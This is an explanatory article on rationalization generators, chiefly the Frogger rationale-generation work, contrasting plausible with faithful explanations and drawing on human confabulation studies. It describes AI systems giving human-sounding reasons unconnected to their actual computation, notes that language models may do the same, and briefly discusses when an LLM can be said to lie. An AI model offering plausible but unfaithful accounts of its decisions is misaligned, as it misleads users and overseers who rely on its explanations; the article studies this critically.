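# Rationalization Generators Trained to Produce Human-Sounding Explanations

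## What a rationalization generator is

A rationalization generator is a system that learns from explanations people have written or spoken, then gives a plausible, human-sounding reason for what it or another system has done. Its training doesn't require that reason to match the computation that produced the output. Researchers have built such generators for game-playing programs, image classifiers and self-driving cars. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also give reasons for their answers, and those reasons may not match the underlying computation either.

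An early example comes from the arcade game *Frogger*, in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and then a river of floating logs. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a neural network to comment on the frog's moves in the first person. For one step to the right, its output began "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and continued "so I needed to move to the right to avoid them". This is a good reason for the move, and a human player might well have given it. The network had learned from similar explanations given by people.

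### What the game-playing program does

The generator supplied reasons for the actions of a program that plays Frogger. That program is the decision system, the general term for any agent, classifier or controller whose output needs a reason. At each moment it receives a state, which is a description of the situation, in this case where the frog, cars and logs are. It can take a few actions, such as moving up, down, left or right. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each state.

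Ehsan and colleagues worked with an agent that learns by tabular Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Such an agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of state *s* and action *a*. The number, written Q(s, a), is the learned action value or Q-value. It estimates how much reward the agent will collect in total if it takes that action now and plays its best afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. After each move the agent receives a reward *r*, lands in a new state *s′*, and shifts the old entry a little:

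Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

α sets the size of the shift, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. Once the table's values stop changing, the agent only has to find the row for the current state and take the action with the largest number.

Suppose the row holds −6 for up, −5 for left, 1 for down and 3 for right. The frog goes right because 3 is the largest value. The program doesn't choose right by noticing a car and wanting to avoid it. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on the method, gives an example of a literal explanation: "the action had the highest Q value given this state".

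The Q-value for "left" is probably low because moving left in that state had ended under a car during training, so the human-sounding sentence may not be far off. But the generator could not check this, because its inputs were the board layout, the frog's position, the last move and the number of lives left, not the Q-values. It would produce the same sentence if a different table favoured the same step for some other reason. Ehsan and colleagues in effect went further in their 2019 user studies, where the generator supplied reasons for moves made by human players. A second version of the generator, which took the whole board as input instead of a window around the frog, explained a step to the right differently, as a way to be "more centered" and so have more time to react.

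### Plausibility and faithfulness

Ehsan and colleagues call the generator's sentence a rationale, meaning an explanation that justifies an action by how a human would think about it. They acknowledge that a rationale need not reveal how the agent decided. The word has a nearly opposite meaning in another line of language processing research, which *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes. There, a rationale is a selection of words from the input, and the classifier uses only those words to make its prediction.

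In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the output. One of their examples is an extra component that learns from textual explanations to write reasons for a model's decisions. This is effectively a rationalization generator, though they don't call it that. They wrote that plausibility dominates in this arrangement and faithfulness is not guaranteed.

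An explanation can have either property without the other. The remark about the highest Q-value is faithful but wouldn't convince most players. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that makes the prediction convincing whether or not the model was correct, so a rationale can be highly plausible even when the move is terrible.

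Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and who assumes the model used that reason to reach its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because a clumsy one would at least make the judge suspicious.

They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation approximates the process behind the output and loses information, so for some inputs it will not match that process. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

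### Justification and introspective explanation

A year before the first Frogger paper, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) made a related distinction between two kinds of explanation in *Generating Visual Explanations*. Their system names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence explaining why. An introspective explanation describes how the network reached its answer, such as that the bird is a western grebe "because filter 2 has a high activation". (A filter is one of the network's learned pattern detectors, and its activation is how strongly it responds to the picture.) A justification describes how the answer fits what anyone can see, such as that the bird is a western grebe "because it has red eyes". Hendricks and colleagues chose to produce justifications because they thought people without a knowledge of computer vision would find them more useful.

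The red eye distinguishes the western grebe from the Laysan albatross, which also has a white neck and black back. A birdwatcher can check the photograph to see that the eye is red, but not to see whether the classifier used it. As far as the sentence shows, the classifier could have relied on the water in the background. The sentence can still serve as a justification, which only has to show that the answer is reasonable given the evidence. It becomes a problem when a reader takes it for an introspective explanation of how the classifier reached its answer.

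The meanings of "explanation" and "justification" vary between fields. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, define an explanation as an account of how a decision was made, and a justification as reasons that aim to make it acceptable to the people who receive it. This is a more demanding definition of justification than Hendricks's, which requires that the evidence support the label, as a red eye supports "western grebe", while a rejected loan applicant wants reasons she could accept as fair. They also found that neither the European Union's data protection regulation nor its AI Act defines "explanation", though both bear on explaining automated decisions.

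### What the training rewards

A rationalization generator is distinguished by how it was trained, and can't be identified from its output alone. "The car slows down because the light is red" could come from a system closely tied to the car's controller or from one with no connection to it. For the 2019 Frogger generator, each training example paired a board and a move with what a human player had said after making that move, and training raised the probability of those words. The agent's Q-table did not affect the training score. Ehsan and colleagues describe their method as translating the agent's "internal state" into language, which sounds introspective, but the phrase refers to the agent's encoding of the board and the move, not the values it used to choose the move.

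The dividing line is easiest to see in the work of Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, because they built systems on both sides of it. Their car's controller has an attention map, a set of weights over the regions of the camera image, and these weights determine how much each region can influence the driving. One of their explanation generators has an attention map of its own, and training minimizes the sum

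L = L_c + L_a − Σ log p(word)

The term L_c is mainly the controller's driving error. L_a penalizes the generator more as its attention map departs from the controller's, and the last term rewards it for reproducing a human annotator's words. Without L_a, the generator is the version that Kim and colleagues call a rationalization. It still receives the controller's outputs, acceleration and change of course, so it has information about the car's behaviour, but no remaining term depends on which parts of the scene influenced the controller.

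A rationalization generator is trained to reproduce what a person said, and no part of its training signal depends on the decision system's internal process. The person usually had no access to that process either. Kim and colleagues' annotators watched dashcam videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors, and the researchers conceded that nobody can collect human explanations of what the controller itself was "thinking".

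In *Recon* (2026), a paper on predicting what individual users will do, a rationalization starts from the context and the finished action. These are not enough to recover the reason, because many different lines of reasoning fit the same pair. *Recon* gives the example of someone who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" are both consistent with the order, but only the second helps explain why the person didn't ask for water.

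A system whose training signal depends on the model's internals is not a rationalization generator, but its explanations can still be false. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, use one network to turn a model's activation, a list of numbers recording its state at one layer, into an English description. A second network reconstructs the activation from that description, and training rewards the first network when the reconstruction is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does.

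### Lies, summaries and errors

A false reason from the Frogger generator is not a lie. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it false, and intends the other person to believe it true. The generator maps board symbols to words, and it can produce false reasons without any such belief or intention. The question is harder for language models. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves the word for cases where the model has the true answer and an incentive to give a false one, such as instructions to act as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. Showing that a model meets these conditions takes evidence beyond the false rationale itself.

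Confabulation is a closer comparison. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws it with patients who, after certain brain lesions, give coherent, confident but false reasons for their behaviour. A rationalization generator resembles these patients in what it produces, a reason unconnected to the cause of the behaviour. The patients believe what they say, but the resemblance is no reason to think that a Frogger network is sincere.

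An explanation can leave things out without being a rationalization. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) describes a program that writes plain-language accounts of predictions by linear classifiers, which score each possible answer, or class, by multiplying every feature of the input by a learned coefficient and adding up the results. A feature's effect on one prediction is its coefficient times its value, and its importance is the coefficient times the feature's average value for that class. The program compares the two to sort features into roles. For example, "normal evidence" is a feature that usually counts for the answer and did so this time, while "missing evidence" usually counts for it but was weak in this case. The program drops negligible features and fills in sentence templates for the rest. The reader doesn't see the coefficients,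 but a large enough change in them changes the text. Biran and McKeown rightly call the result a justification, and unlike the bird sentences, it is tied to the classifier's computation. For more complex models they use a linear approximation, so the text reflects the model's computation only as well as the approximation does.

Unfaithfulness is also different from ordinary error. One participant in the 2019 Frogger study complained of rationales that mentioned an object not on the screen. This was an error because the generator's task was to produce what a player would say about that board. More data or a better network should make such errors rarer, but wouldn't remove unfaithfulness. Even if a generator matched human commentary perfectly, there would be no guarantee that its sentences reflected the Q-table.

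### The change of name

In 2017 Ehsan and colleagues called their method "AI rationalization" and defined it as producing an explanation for an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They distinguished it from "explanation", which they took to imply an accurate account of the underlying process. By 2019 they had switched to "rationale generation" because they wanted to signal that the agency lies with the human who receives and interprets the sentence, not with the agent that produces it. They also worried that "rationalization" suggests making excuses, often for something controversial.

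The second reason is understandable, since stepping away from a car needs no excuse. But in everyday English, a rationalization is a reason someone supplies afterwards, which is what the generator produces, while the rationale for a decision is normally the reason behind it. The change therefore removed a warning from the name, although the 2019 paper kept that warning in its text.

Both "rationalization" and "rationale" remain in use. *Recon* reserves "rationalization" for a reason constructed by starting from the finished action. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), which concerns language models' accounts of human choices, uses "rationale generation" for producing coherent, plausible accounts. It calls an account an "explanation" only when there is evidence that the account tracks what produced the choice.

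## Why its designers wanted human-sounding explanations

When a robot on a search and rescue mission does something unexpected, its operator wants to know why. Ehsan and colleagues began their 2017 paper with this kind of situation. They assumed that the operator knows little about AI and might respond to an explanation by trying again, giving the robot more training or reporting a bug to its manufacturer. Neither a table of Q-values nor a fuller account of the algorithm would help the operator much. In the paper's longer example of a literal explanation, the agent describes exploring possible future states and actions, and finishes with "iterative application of the Bellman update equation", the mathematics behind the rule for revising Q-values.

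*Frogger* was a small, safe version of this problem. Looking back on the project in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) explained that anyone can learn the game and form intuitions about it, but the algorithm that learned to play it is unintuitive to non-experts. They first wanted an "existence proof" that a system could generate rationales people found satisfactory. They compared a rationale to a person's "inner monologue" spoken aloud.

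### The designers' argument

The case that Ehsan and colleagues made for such rationales has four premises:

1. Non-experts can't use a system's internal quantities, but they understand ordinary language.
2. A system that communicates like a person gives users more satisfaction, confidence and rapport, and makes them more willing to use it.
3. A generator can produce a rationale fast enough for a person and a machine to work together in real time.
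4. People also explain themselves without full access to what produced their behaviour, and other people accept those explanations.

Ehsan and colleagues tested the claim about satisfaction in user studies. In 2019, they added that users' perceptions influence their trust in a system, which is crucial to whether they adopt it. They drew on the Technology Acceptance Model from information systems research, which explains people's expectations of a product by how useful and easy to use it seems. They thought such models left out qualities that matter for an agent that explains itself, such as whether it seems humanlike. A Communications of the ACM article on the 2019 study described a fear among people working in AI that users would be reluctant to embrace systems whose recommendations they couldn't understand.

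Researchers in neighbouring fields had similar motives. Hendricks and colleagues also had non-experts in mind for their bird classifier, and Kim and colleagues expected textual explanations to help users accept self-driving cars. It is reasonable to want users to accept a system that works well, but a false reason can persuade them as easily as a true one. This motive alone therefore gives a designer no reason to prefer a faithful explanation unless users can tell the difference.

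The argument from speed is weaker for *Frogger* than for large networks, because the *Frogger* agent could display its handful of Q-values immediately. An accurate account of a large network that a person can follow takes much longer to produce, so a quick rationale would save time but sacrifice "absolute accuracy", in the 2017 paper's phrase.

Both papers concede that when users need deeper explanations, designers may have to supplement rationales with other kinds of explanation or visualization. This limitation matters a lot for the search and rescue robot. An operator who wants to fix a fault needs to know its cause, and with only a rationale could waste a lot of effort retraining the robot to change reasoning it never used.

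The papers also differ on how much a rationale offers by itself. In 2017 it had to give some insight into *what* the agent was doing, but by 2019 it was supposed to give insight into *why* the agent had made its decision. The generator didn't have the Q-values, so it could only offer insight into what the agent was doing. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, was more careful, telling Communications of the ACM that the rationales only justify the selected actions.

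### How well people explain themselves

The comparison with people is the most important premise because it makes an unfaithful explanation seem acceptable. Ehsan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people who aren't fully conscious of their reasons will probably come up with a plausible explanation on the spot when pressed, and that we accept it as some insight into another mind. The 2019 paper cites the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor to support a similar idea.

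Psychologists had been collecting evidence on this for decades. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone, when asked directly, denied that it could have had an effect.

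Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. Most people missed the hardest solution until Maier, wandering around the room, casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they had tied a weight to a cord and turned it into a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the hint. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. All of these people said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had not. One participant, a psychology professor, said the solution came with an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

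Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause the response, using theories of cause and effect shared within their culture. If so, an outsider who hears only a brief description of the situation should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on a job applicant and varying five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and said how each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not read the file guessed what influence each detail would have. The researchers measured each detail's true effect by comparing the ratings of participants who had read it with the ratings of those who hadn't.

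| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Participants' reports were accurate for the intelligence ratings, where the culture has clear ideas about what ought to count, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings, participants' reports had little or no relation to the true effects.

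If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people resemble rationalization generators quite closely. The *Frogger* network also learned from many people's explanations which reason usually goes with which action.

The evidence is less decisive than it sounds. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that participants might have been right to say something else mattered more. They also said their studies didn't show that people could never be accurate. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) is harsher, calling their review of earlier research selective and arguing that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant study and found evidence that participants did have access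 to their own mental processes.

A card trick avoids some of these problems. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including every later sign of detection, the figure was no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces were less alike.

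In many of the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that couldn't have been true, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn. Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found these explanations as emotional, specific and certain as those for real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect, and that participants weren't simply afraid to say something was odd. Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

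These experiments show that people can give a confident, detailed reason for a choice they never made. They don't show how often this happens when nobody has swapped the cards, or that we knowingly accept such reasons. A friend who had watched the trick would stop believing that dark hair explained the choice. We usually accept other people's explanations because we assume they are roughly true, but the designers' argument holds only if we accept them even after learning that they may not be.

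### Whether a false reason can be useful

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that rationalizing can improve a person's later reasoning. Much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which don't work by reasoning from beliefs and desires but which evolution and experience have made good guides to action. Cushman's example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, with no belief that heights are dangerous. The infant then adopts that belief to make sense of what it did. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". The belief wasn't why the infant pulled back, but heights are dangerous, and the infant can now take that into account when planning.

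Rationalization is useful only if the behaviour was sensible. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and goes to the living room. If that person then decided that the cookies must be in the living room, they would add a false belief to a mistaken action.

The *Frogger* agent can't benefit from its rationales, because they never feed back into its Q-table, but a person watching it might. The table contains information from many rounds of trial and error, much as an infant's instinct contains information from evolution. Someone who reads that staying near the centre leaves more time to react could learn something true about the game, even though the rationale is a false account of the agent. But if the move was a mistake, they will learn the mistake from a persuasive rationale.

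Cushman's account of human rationalization is also controversial. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) objects that rationalizing introduces inaccuracies into the picture of the world that a person needs for planning. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalizing sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate. Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, deny that the data show that rationalizing improves reasoning or decisions. They think people rationalize to protect their reputations, and that rationalizations affect behaviour because our peers hold us accountable.

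### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A person who explains a decision has a mind like the listener's and can answer questions, and other people can hold them to what they said. These advantages can make a human explanation useful even when it is partly invented. A separate text generator like the one for *Frogger* has none of them.

The shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson described are theories about people. Someone who guesses at their own motives is applying those theories to a human mind, and for the intelligence ratings the guesses were nearly perfect. There is much less reason to expect the same theories to fit a Q-table. One reason Ehsan and colleagues gave for using *Frogger* was that conventional learning algorithms don't learn to play it the way people do.

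A listener can also ask a person whether they would have made the same move on an empty road, and notice if the answer doesn't fit what the person said before. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that users of their system could not contest a rationale or ask for a different kind of explanation, and suggested adding both abilities later. Today's chatbots will answer any number of follow-up questions, but if the same generator writes the answers without any further access to the decision, those answers are just more rationales.

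The difference in accountability is probably the most important. Suppose a manager says she rejected an application because it arrived late, when in fact she disliked the applicant. If she later accepts a late application from a friend, her staff can quote her explanation back to her. To avoid this, she may start enforcing the deadline, and the reason she gave falsely the first time then becomes the real reason for later decisions. In *Frogger*, the generator's explanations don't affect the agent's later moves. The generator may produce a sentence about staying near the centre for safety, and the agent will still head for the edge on the next move if that move has the highest value in the Q-table.

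The designers' best reply is that a rationale can be useful without describing anything inside the agent. People often predict a complex system by treating it as if it had goals and beliefs, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. An agent that has learned to cross the road safely will mostly behave as if it wants to avoid cars, so someone who thinks of it this way can predict many of its moves. A rationale in these terms describes a pattern in the agent's behaviour, and researchers can check whether it helps people predict what the agent does next. I expect rationales to help least when the agent has learned some quirk that no human player has, which is also when an operator most needs an explanation.

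### Explaining a car by its goals

People seem to take the intentional stance towards machines. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) collected a dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). They asked 54 people to watch short animated traffic scenes, shown from above, and write about the behaviour of a blue car. In one scene, the car slows down, turns right and stops for pedestrians. In response to four prompts per scene, participants described the car's actions, explained why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal, explained how the situation influenced it, and described changes that would have made it act differently.

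Another 382 people then rated the answers to all but the first prompt. They rated explanations from the prompts about goals and influences slightly higher for quality than those about how things could have gone differently, with about the same advantage for both. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. People also mentioned purposes without being asked to, using phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to" in 38% of the plain descriptions.

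To see whether it mattered who was driving, Gyevnar and colleagues called the vehicle a "self-driving car" for half of the writers and a "car" for the rest. This made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations or to how much they seemed to refer to goals. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the second group never read that a human was driving, and the questions for raters always called the vehicle a self-driving car. The study therefore shows that people write about a car in much the same way whether or not they have been told that it drives itself, but not how readers would judge the same sentence about a human driver and about a machine.

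The preference for goals may not hold everywhere either. In earlier experiments with simpler systems, such as a program that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, people were more satisfied with explanations of what would have changed the result. Those explanations also helped them more in predicting the system. Gyevnar and colleagues measured only how good the explanations seemed, so they left open whether explanations that mention goals help anyone predict a self-driving car. They also warned that a company could use such explanations after an accident to draw attention away from the car's designers.

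HEADD supports the designers' view that explanations in human terms come naturally, even for machines. But an explanation in terms of goals doesn't have to be a rationalization. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that some driving systems plan explicitly with goals, which makes their decisions easier to explain this way. If such a system changes lanes because its planner's goal is the next exit, "it moved over to reach the exit" is both natural and true.

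### From acceptance to reflection

By 2020, Ehsan and Riedl were questioning whether designers should always aim to have people accept a machine's explanations. They described a common impulse to build trust by nudging people to find an explanation plausible and accept it. Their *Frogger* work had shown that this could work, but no model is always right, and they suggested that some systems should encourage reasonable scepticism instead. Ehsan later developed this concern into a warning about misplaced trust.

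Their main example was a hospital where software sets the order in which radiologists review cases. A bad order might delay a report, or it might leave an emergency trauma patient unnoticed. An explanation that always persuades the radiologist to accept the software's order would be dangerous in the second case. Ehsan and Riedl asked how researchers could evaluate explanations designed to make people reflect, but did not have an answer.

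## How the Frogger rationale generator works

Ehsan and colleagues built two versions of the generator, one in 2017 and one in 2019. Both treat explanation as translation into English from a string of symbols that describes the board and the frog's move. A translation network learns from many pairs of matching texts. No such collection existed for *Frogger*, so the researchers made one.

### Collecting the explanations

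For the first version, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 12 players online from Asia, Europe and North America. They all played the same level while voicing their thoughts as if to another person, a method called a think-aloud protocol. A transcription service turned the recordings into text. The players then picked out their important remarks and matched each one to an action and a stage of the level, such as the rows of cars. This produced 225 pairs of actions and explanations.

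This is very little data for a neural network. Natural speech also makes errors hard to count, since many different sentences can suit the same move. The researchers therefore sorted the remarks into clusters and wrote a grammar, a set of rules that links each kind of situation to suitable sentences. They used the grammar to generate an explanation for every possible step on a map, then trained the network on these synthetic sentences. Ehsan and colleagues described the network's task as learning to reproduce the grammar, so the first generator imitated players only indirectly, through the researchers' rules.

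The grammar selected its rule based on a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state before the move, a is the action and s₂ is the state after it. The network received the same triple, so its rationale could draw on an outcome that hadn't happened yet when the agent chose its action. Suppose the frog steps forward and a car then drives through the square it just left. "I moved up to get out of the car's way" fits the triple, but a Q-learning agent only looks up the row for s₁ and doesn't predict where the car will go next.

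A careful player could often have predicted s₂. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) describes a version of the game in which cars and logs move one space per time step in a fixed pattern. The researchers also tested a condition in which one move in five failed and the frog did something else. In that condition, s₂ depends partly on luck, and a generator that receives it could explain a lucky accident as if it had been planned.

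Writing a grammar takes a lot of work, so for the second version Ehsan and colleagues trained the network directly on what players said. They recruited 60 people, who each spent about 36 minutes and together gave more than 2,000 explanations. After every move, the game paused for 10 seconds and turned on the player's microphone, and speech-recognition software transcribed the explanation. Players could take more or less time, correct the transcript, or press a button to reuse their last explanation when they repeated a move. At the end, they stepped through a replay and could edit their explanations again.

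The researchers did not clean the transcripts by hand. The software probably transcribed "log" as "law", and the network learned the mistake. One of the generator's rationales expresses worry about what happens if "the law goes to the right of the screen", and another expresses a desire for the "laws" to line up.

This procedure also lets hindsight influence the explanations. Players explained each move after seeing where it had led, and could revise the explanation once they knew how the whole game had gone. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, a workshop paper on the same system by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, matched each explanation to an image of the game from when the player gave it, after the move. The second generator had no separate s₂ in its input, but the board it received may already have shown the move's result.

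### From the board to a sentence

The *Frogger* board is a grid, and each square holds a small picture, such as a car, a log or the frog. The researchers serialized the board by replacing each picture with a symbol and laying the squares out in a single line. In the second version, they also added the frog's position, its last action and the number of lives left. The input in the workshop paper is always 261 symbols long and uses a vocabulary of 491, while the output uses a vocabulary of 1,104 words.

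An encoder-decoder network turns this string into a sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, explain the basic design. The encoder reads the input one symbol at a time and keeps updating a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that summarizes what it has read so far. The decoder starts from the final summary and writes one word at a time, taking into account the words it has already written. If x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the output, the probability of the whole sentence is

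p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

A single summary of fixed length can't hold everything in a long input. Bahdanau and colleagues found that translations from the basic design got much worse as sentences grew longer. Their solution, attention, lets the decoder look back at the whole input before it writes each word. The encoder keeps a hidden state hᵢ for every position i in the input. The network gives each position a score eᵢ for its relevance to the next word, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

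αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)  and  c = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

The decoder uses the average c to choose the word. When Bahdanau and colleagues' network translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put most of the weight for the first word, "zone", on "Area", then moved backwards through the English phrase.

Both *Frogger* generators used the attention method that Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) developed for translating between English and German. Luong and colleagues excluded training sentences longer than 50 words, so an input of 261 symbols was very long by comparison. When the generator writes "car", much of the attention weight may fall on a square that contains a car. This would show which square influenced the word, but not which square influenced the frog's move, because the agent plays no part in computing the weights.

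| | 2017 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 12 | 60 |
| Explanations from players | 225 | More than 2,000 |
| Training sentences | Written by a grammar | Transcribed speech |
| Input | State before, action, state after | Board, position, last action, lives |
| Type of unit | LSTM, hidden size 300 | GRU, hidden size 256 |
| Passes through the training data | 50 | 100 |

LSTM and GRU units are two designs for the part of the network that updates the hidden state. Both use learned gates to control what the network keeps and discards. Ehsan and colleagues chose GRUs for the second version because the dataset was small.

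To stop the first network from memorizing particular boards, they had also copied training examples until every grammar rule had 1,000, then blanked out a random 30% of the rows in each map. On new states from the same map, the trained network's sentences matched the right grammar rule most of the time.

Training a translation network means adjusting it to minimize the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the training pairs. To see what this rewards, suppose ten players stepped right on exactly the same board. Seven said they were avoiding cars and three said they wanted to be nearer the centre. If the generator gives the first reason probability q and the second 1 − q, its loss on these examples is

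−7 log q − 3 log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = 0.7. The ideal generator therefore gives each reason as often as people gave it for that move on that board. The loss doesn't depend on whether either reason was true of the players, let alone of the agent.

### Two views of the board

Ehsan and colleagues trained the 2019 generator in two configurations. The focused view contains only a 7 by 7 window around the frog. They chose this window because they had found that a tabular Q-learning agent could learn to play well with it. The complete view contains the whole board, but each square had a 20% chance of being replaced by a dummy value during training. They expected the focused view to produce short rationales about immediate dangers and the complete view to produce longer ones that looked further ahead.

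For a step to the right, the focused view produced the remark about cars to the left and in front, and the complete view produced the one about being "more centered". The main reasons for three other moves were:

| Move | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Up | "The path in front of me was clear" | "making sure that the truck won't hit me" |
| Left | "so I can jump onto the next log" | "the logs and top or not going to reach me in time" |
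| Down | "so that I do not fall off" | "the middle log was not going to come in time" |

The complete-view rationale for moving down also describes a plan to wait until three logs line up before jumping. This makes the agent sound more thoughtful, but the move is the same in both columns, and only the generator and its input differ.

In the focused view, the generator shares the agent's window, which extends three squares from the frog in each direction. This stops the generator from using squares that the agent never received, but it can still mention a car inside the window that made no difference to the agent's choice. Ehsan and Riedl's statement in their 2020 retrospective that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering" is therefore too strong. They expected the complete view to use information that the algorithm does not consider. This is a serious problem for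 anyone who wants to know why the agent moved, because a rationale could cite a log five squares away, which can't have influenced the agent's choice.

### Why a rationale carries no information about the process

Let z stand for whatever goes on inside the agent when it chooses, such as a comparison of Q-values. Let s be the state, a the action and r the rationale. The probability of each word in r depends on the input, the earlier words and the generator's trained weights. The input contains s and a but not z, and the weights no longer change after training. Multiplying the word probabilities together therefore gives

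p(r | s, a, z) = p(r | s, a)

Given the state and action, the rationale is statistically independent of the process that produced the action. This is also true of the 2017 version, whose input included the next state, because the next state depends on the current state and the action, not on why the agent took it.

Consider two agents on the same board, with cars to the left and in front. The first is a Q-learning agent with the rewards that Harrison and colleagues used, which are +100 for reaching the goal, −10 for dying and −1 for any other move. Suppose it can reach the goal in ten moves if it steps right, eleven if it waits, and twelve if it steps back. Stepping up or left puts it under a car. If each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the value of stepping right is

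100 × 0.9⁹ − (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁸) ≈ 32.6

The same calculation gives 28.4 for waiting and 24.5 for stepping back, while up and left are each worth −10. The agent compares the five numbers and goes right.

The second agent is a program whose only instruction is to go right. It has no values to compare and doesn't use the board.

The generator receives the same string for both agents, so it is equally likely to produce a given rationale, such as a sentence about avoiding cars, for either one. That sentence is roughly true of the Q-learning agent, because the cars are why up and left have low values, but it is false of the second agent, which would have moved right even on an empty road or into the path of a truck.

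Someone who watched the second agent on a few more boards would soon be able to tell it from the first, but more observation can't distinguish every pair of agents. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that for any policy there is an agent that follows it by maximizing a reward and another that follows it while ignoring rewards. The reward-maximizing agent can be given a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy selects and 0 for any other. A third agent follows the same policy by minimizing the negative of that reward.

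Armstrong and Mindermann studied how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They argue that preferring the simplest account of the behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because an account in which the agent ignores rewards is among the simplest. One can easily build such an agent for *Frogger* by recording the best action for each state in the Q-table and discarding the values. This agent will make the same moves as the original on every board, and the generator will give it the same rationales, but it never compares one action with another.

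Ehsan and colleagues present it as a strength that their method works for any agent, regardless of its training, so one generator can serve every program that plays the game. But because the method needs no information about how an agent decides, it will also give the same explanation for agents that decide differently. Ehsan and colleagues were blunter about this in the workshop paper than in 2019, writing that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process".

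*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) warned that plausible rationalizations of this kind may increase trust without basing it on how the agent makes decisions. The survey nonetheless lists the *Frogger* work under "feature importance", a category for explanations that identify which features of a state affected the agent's choice, although the generator can only guess at these.

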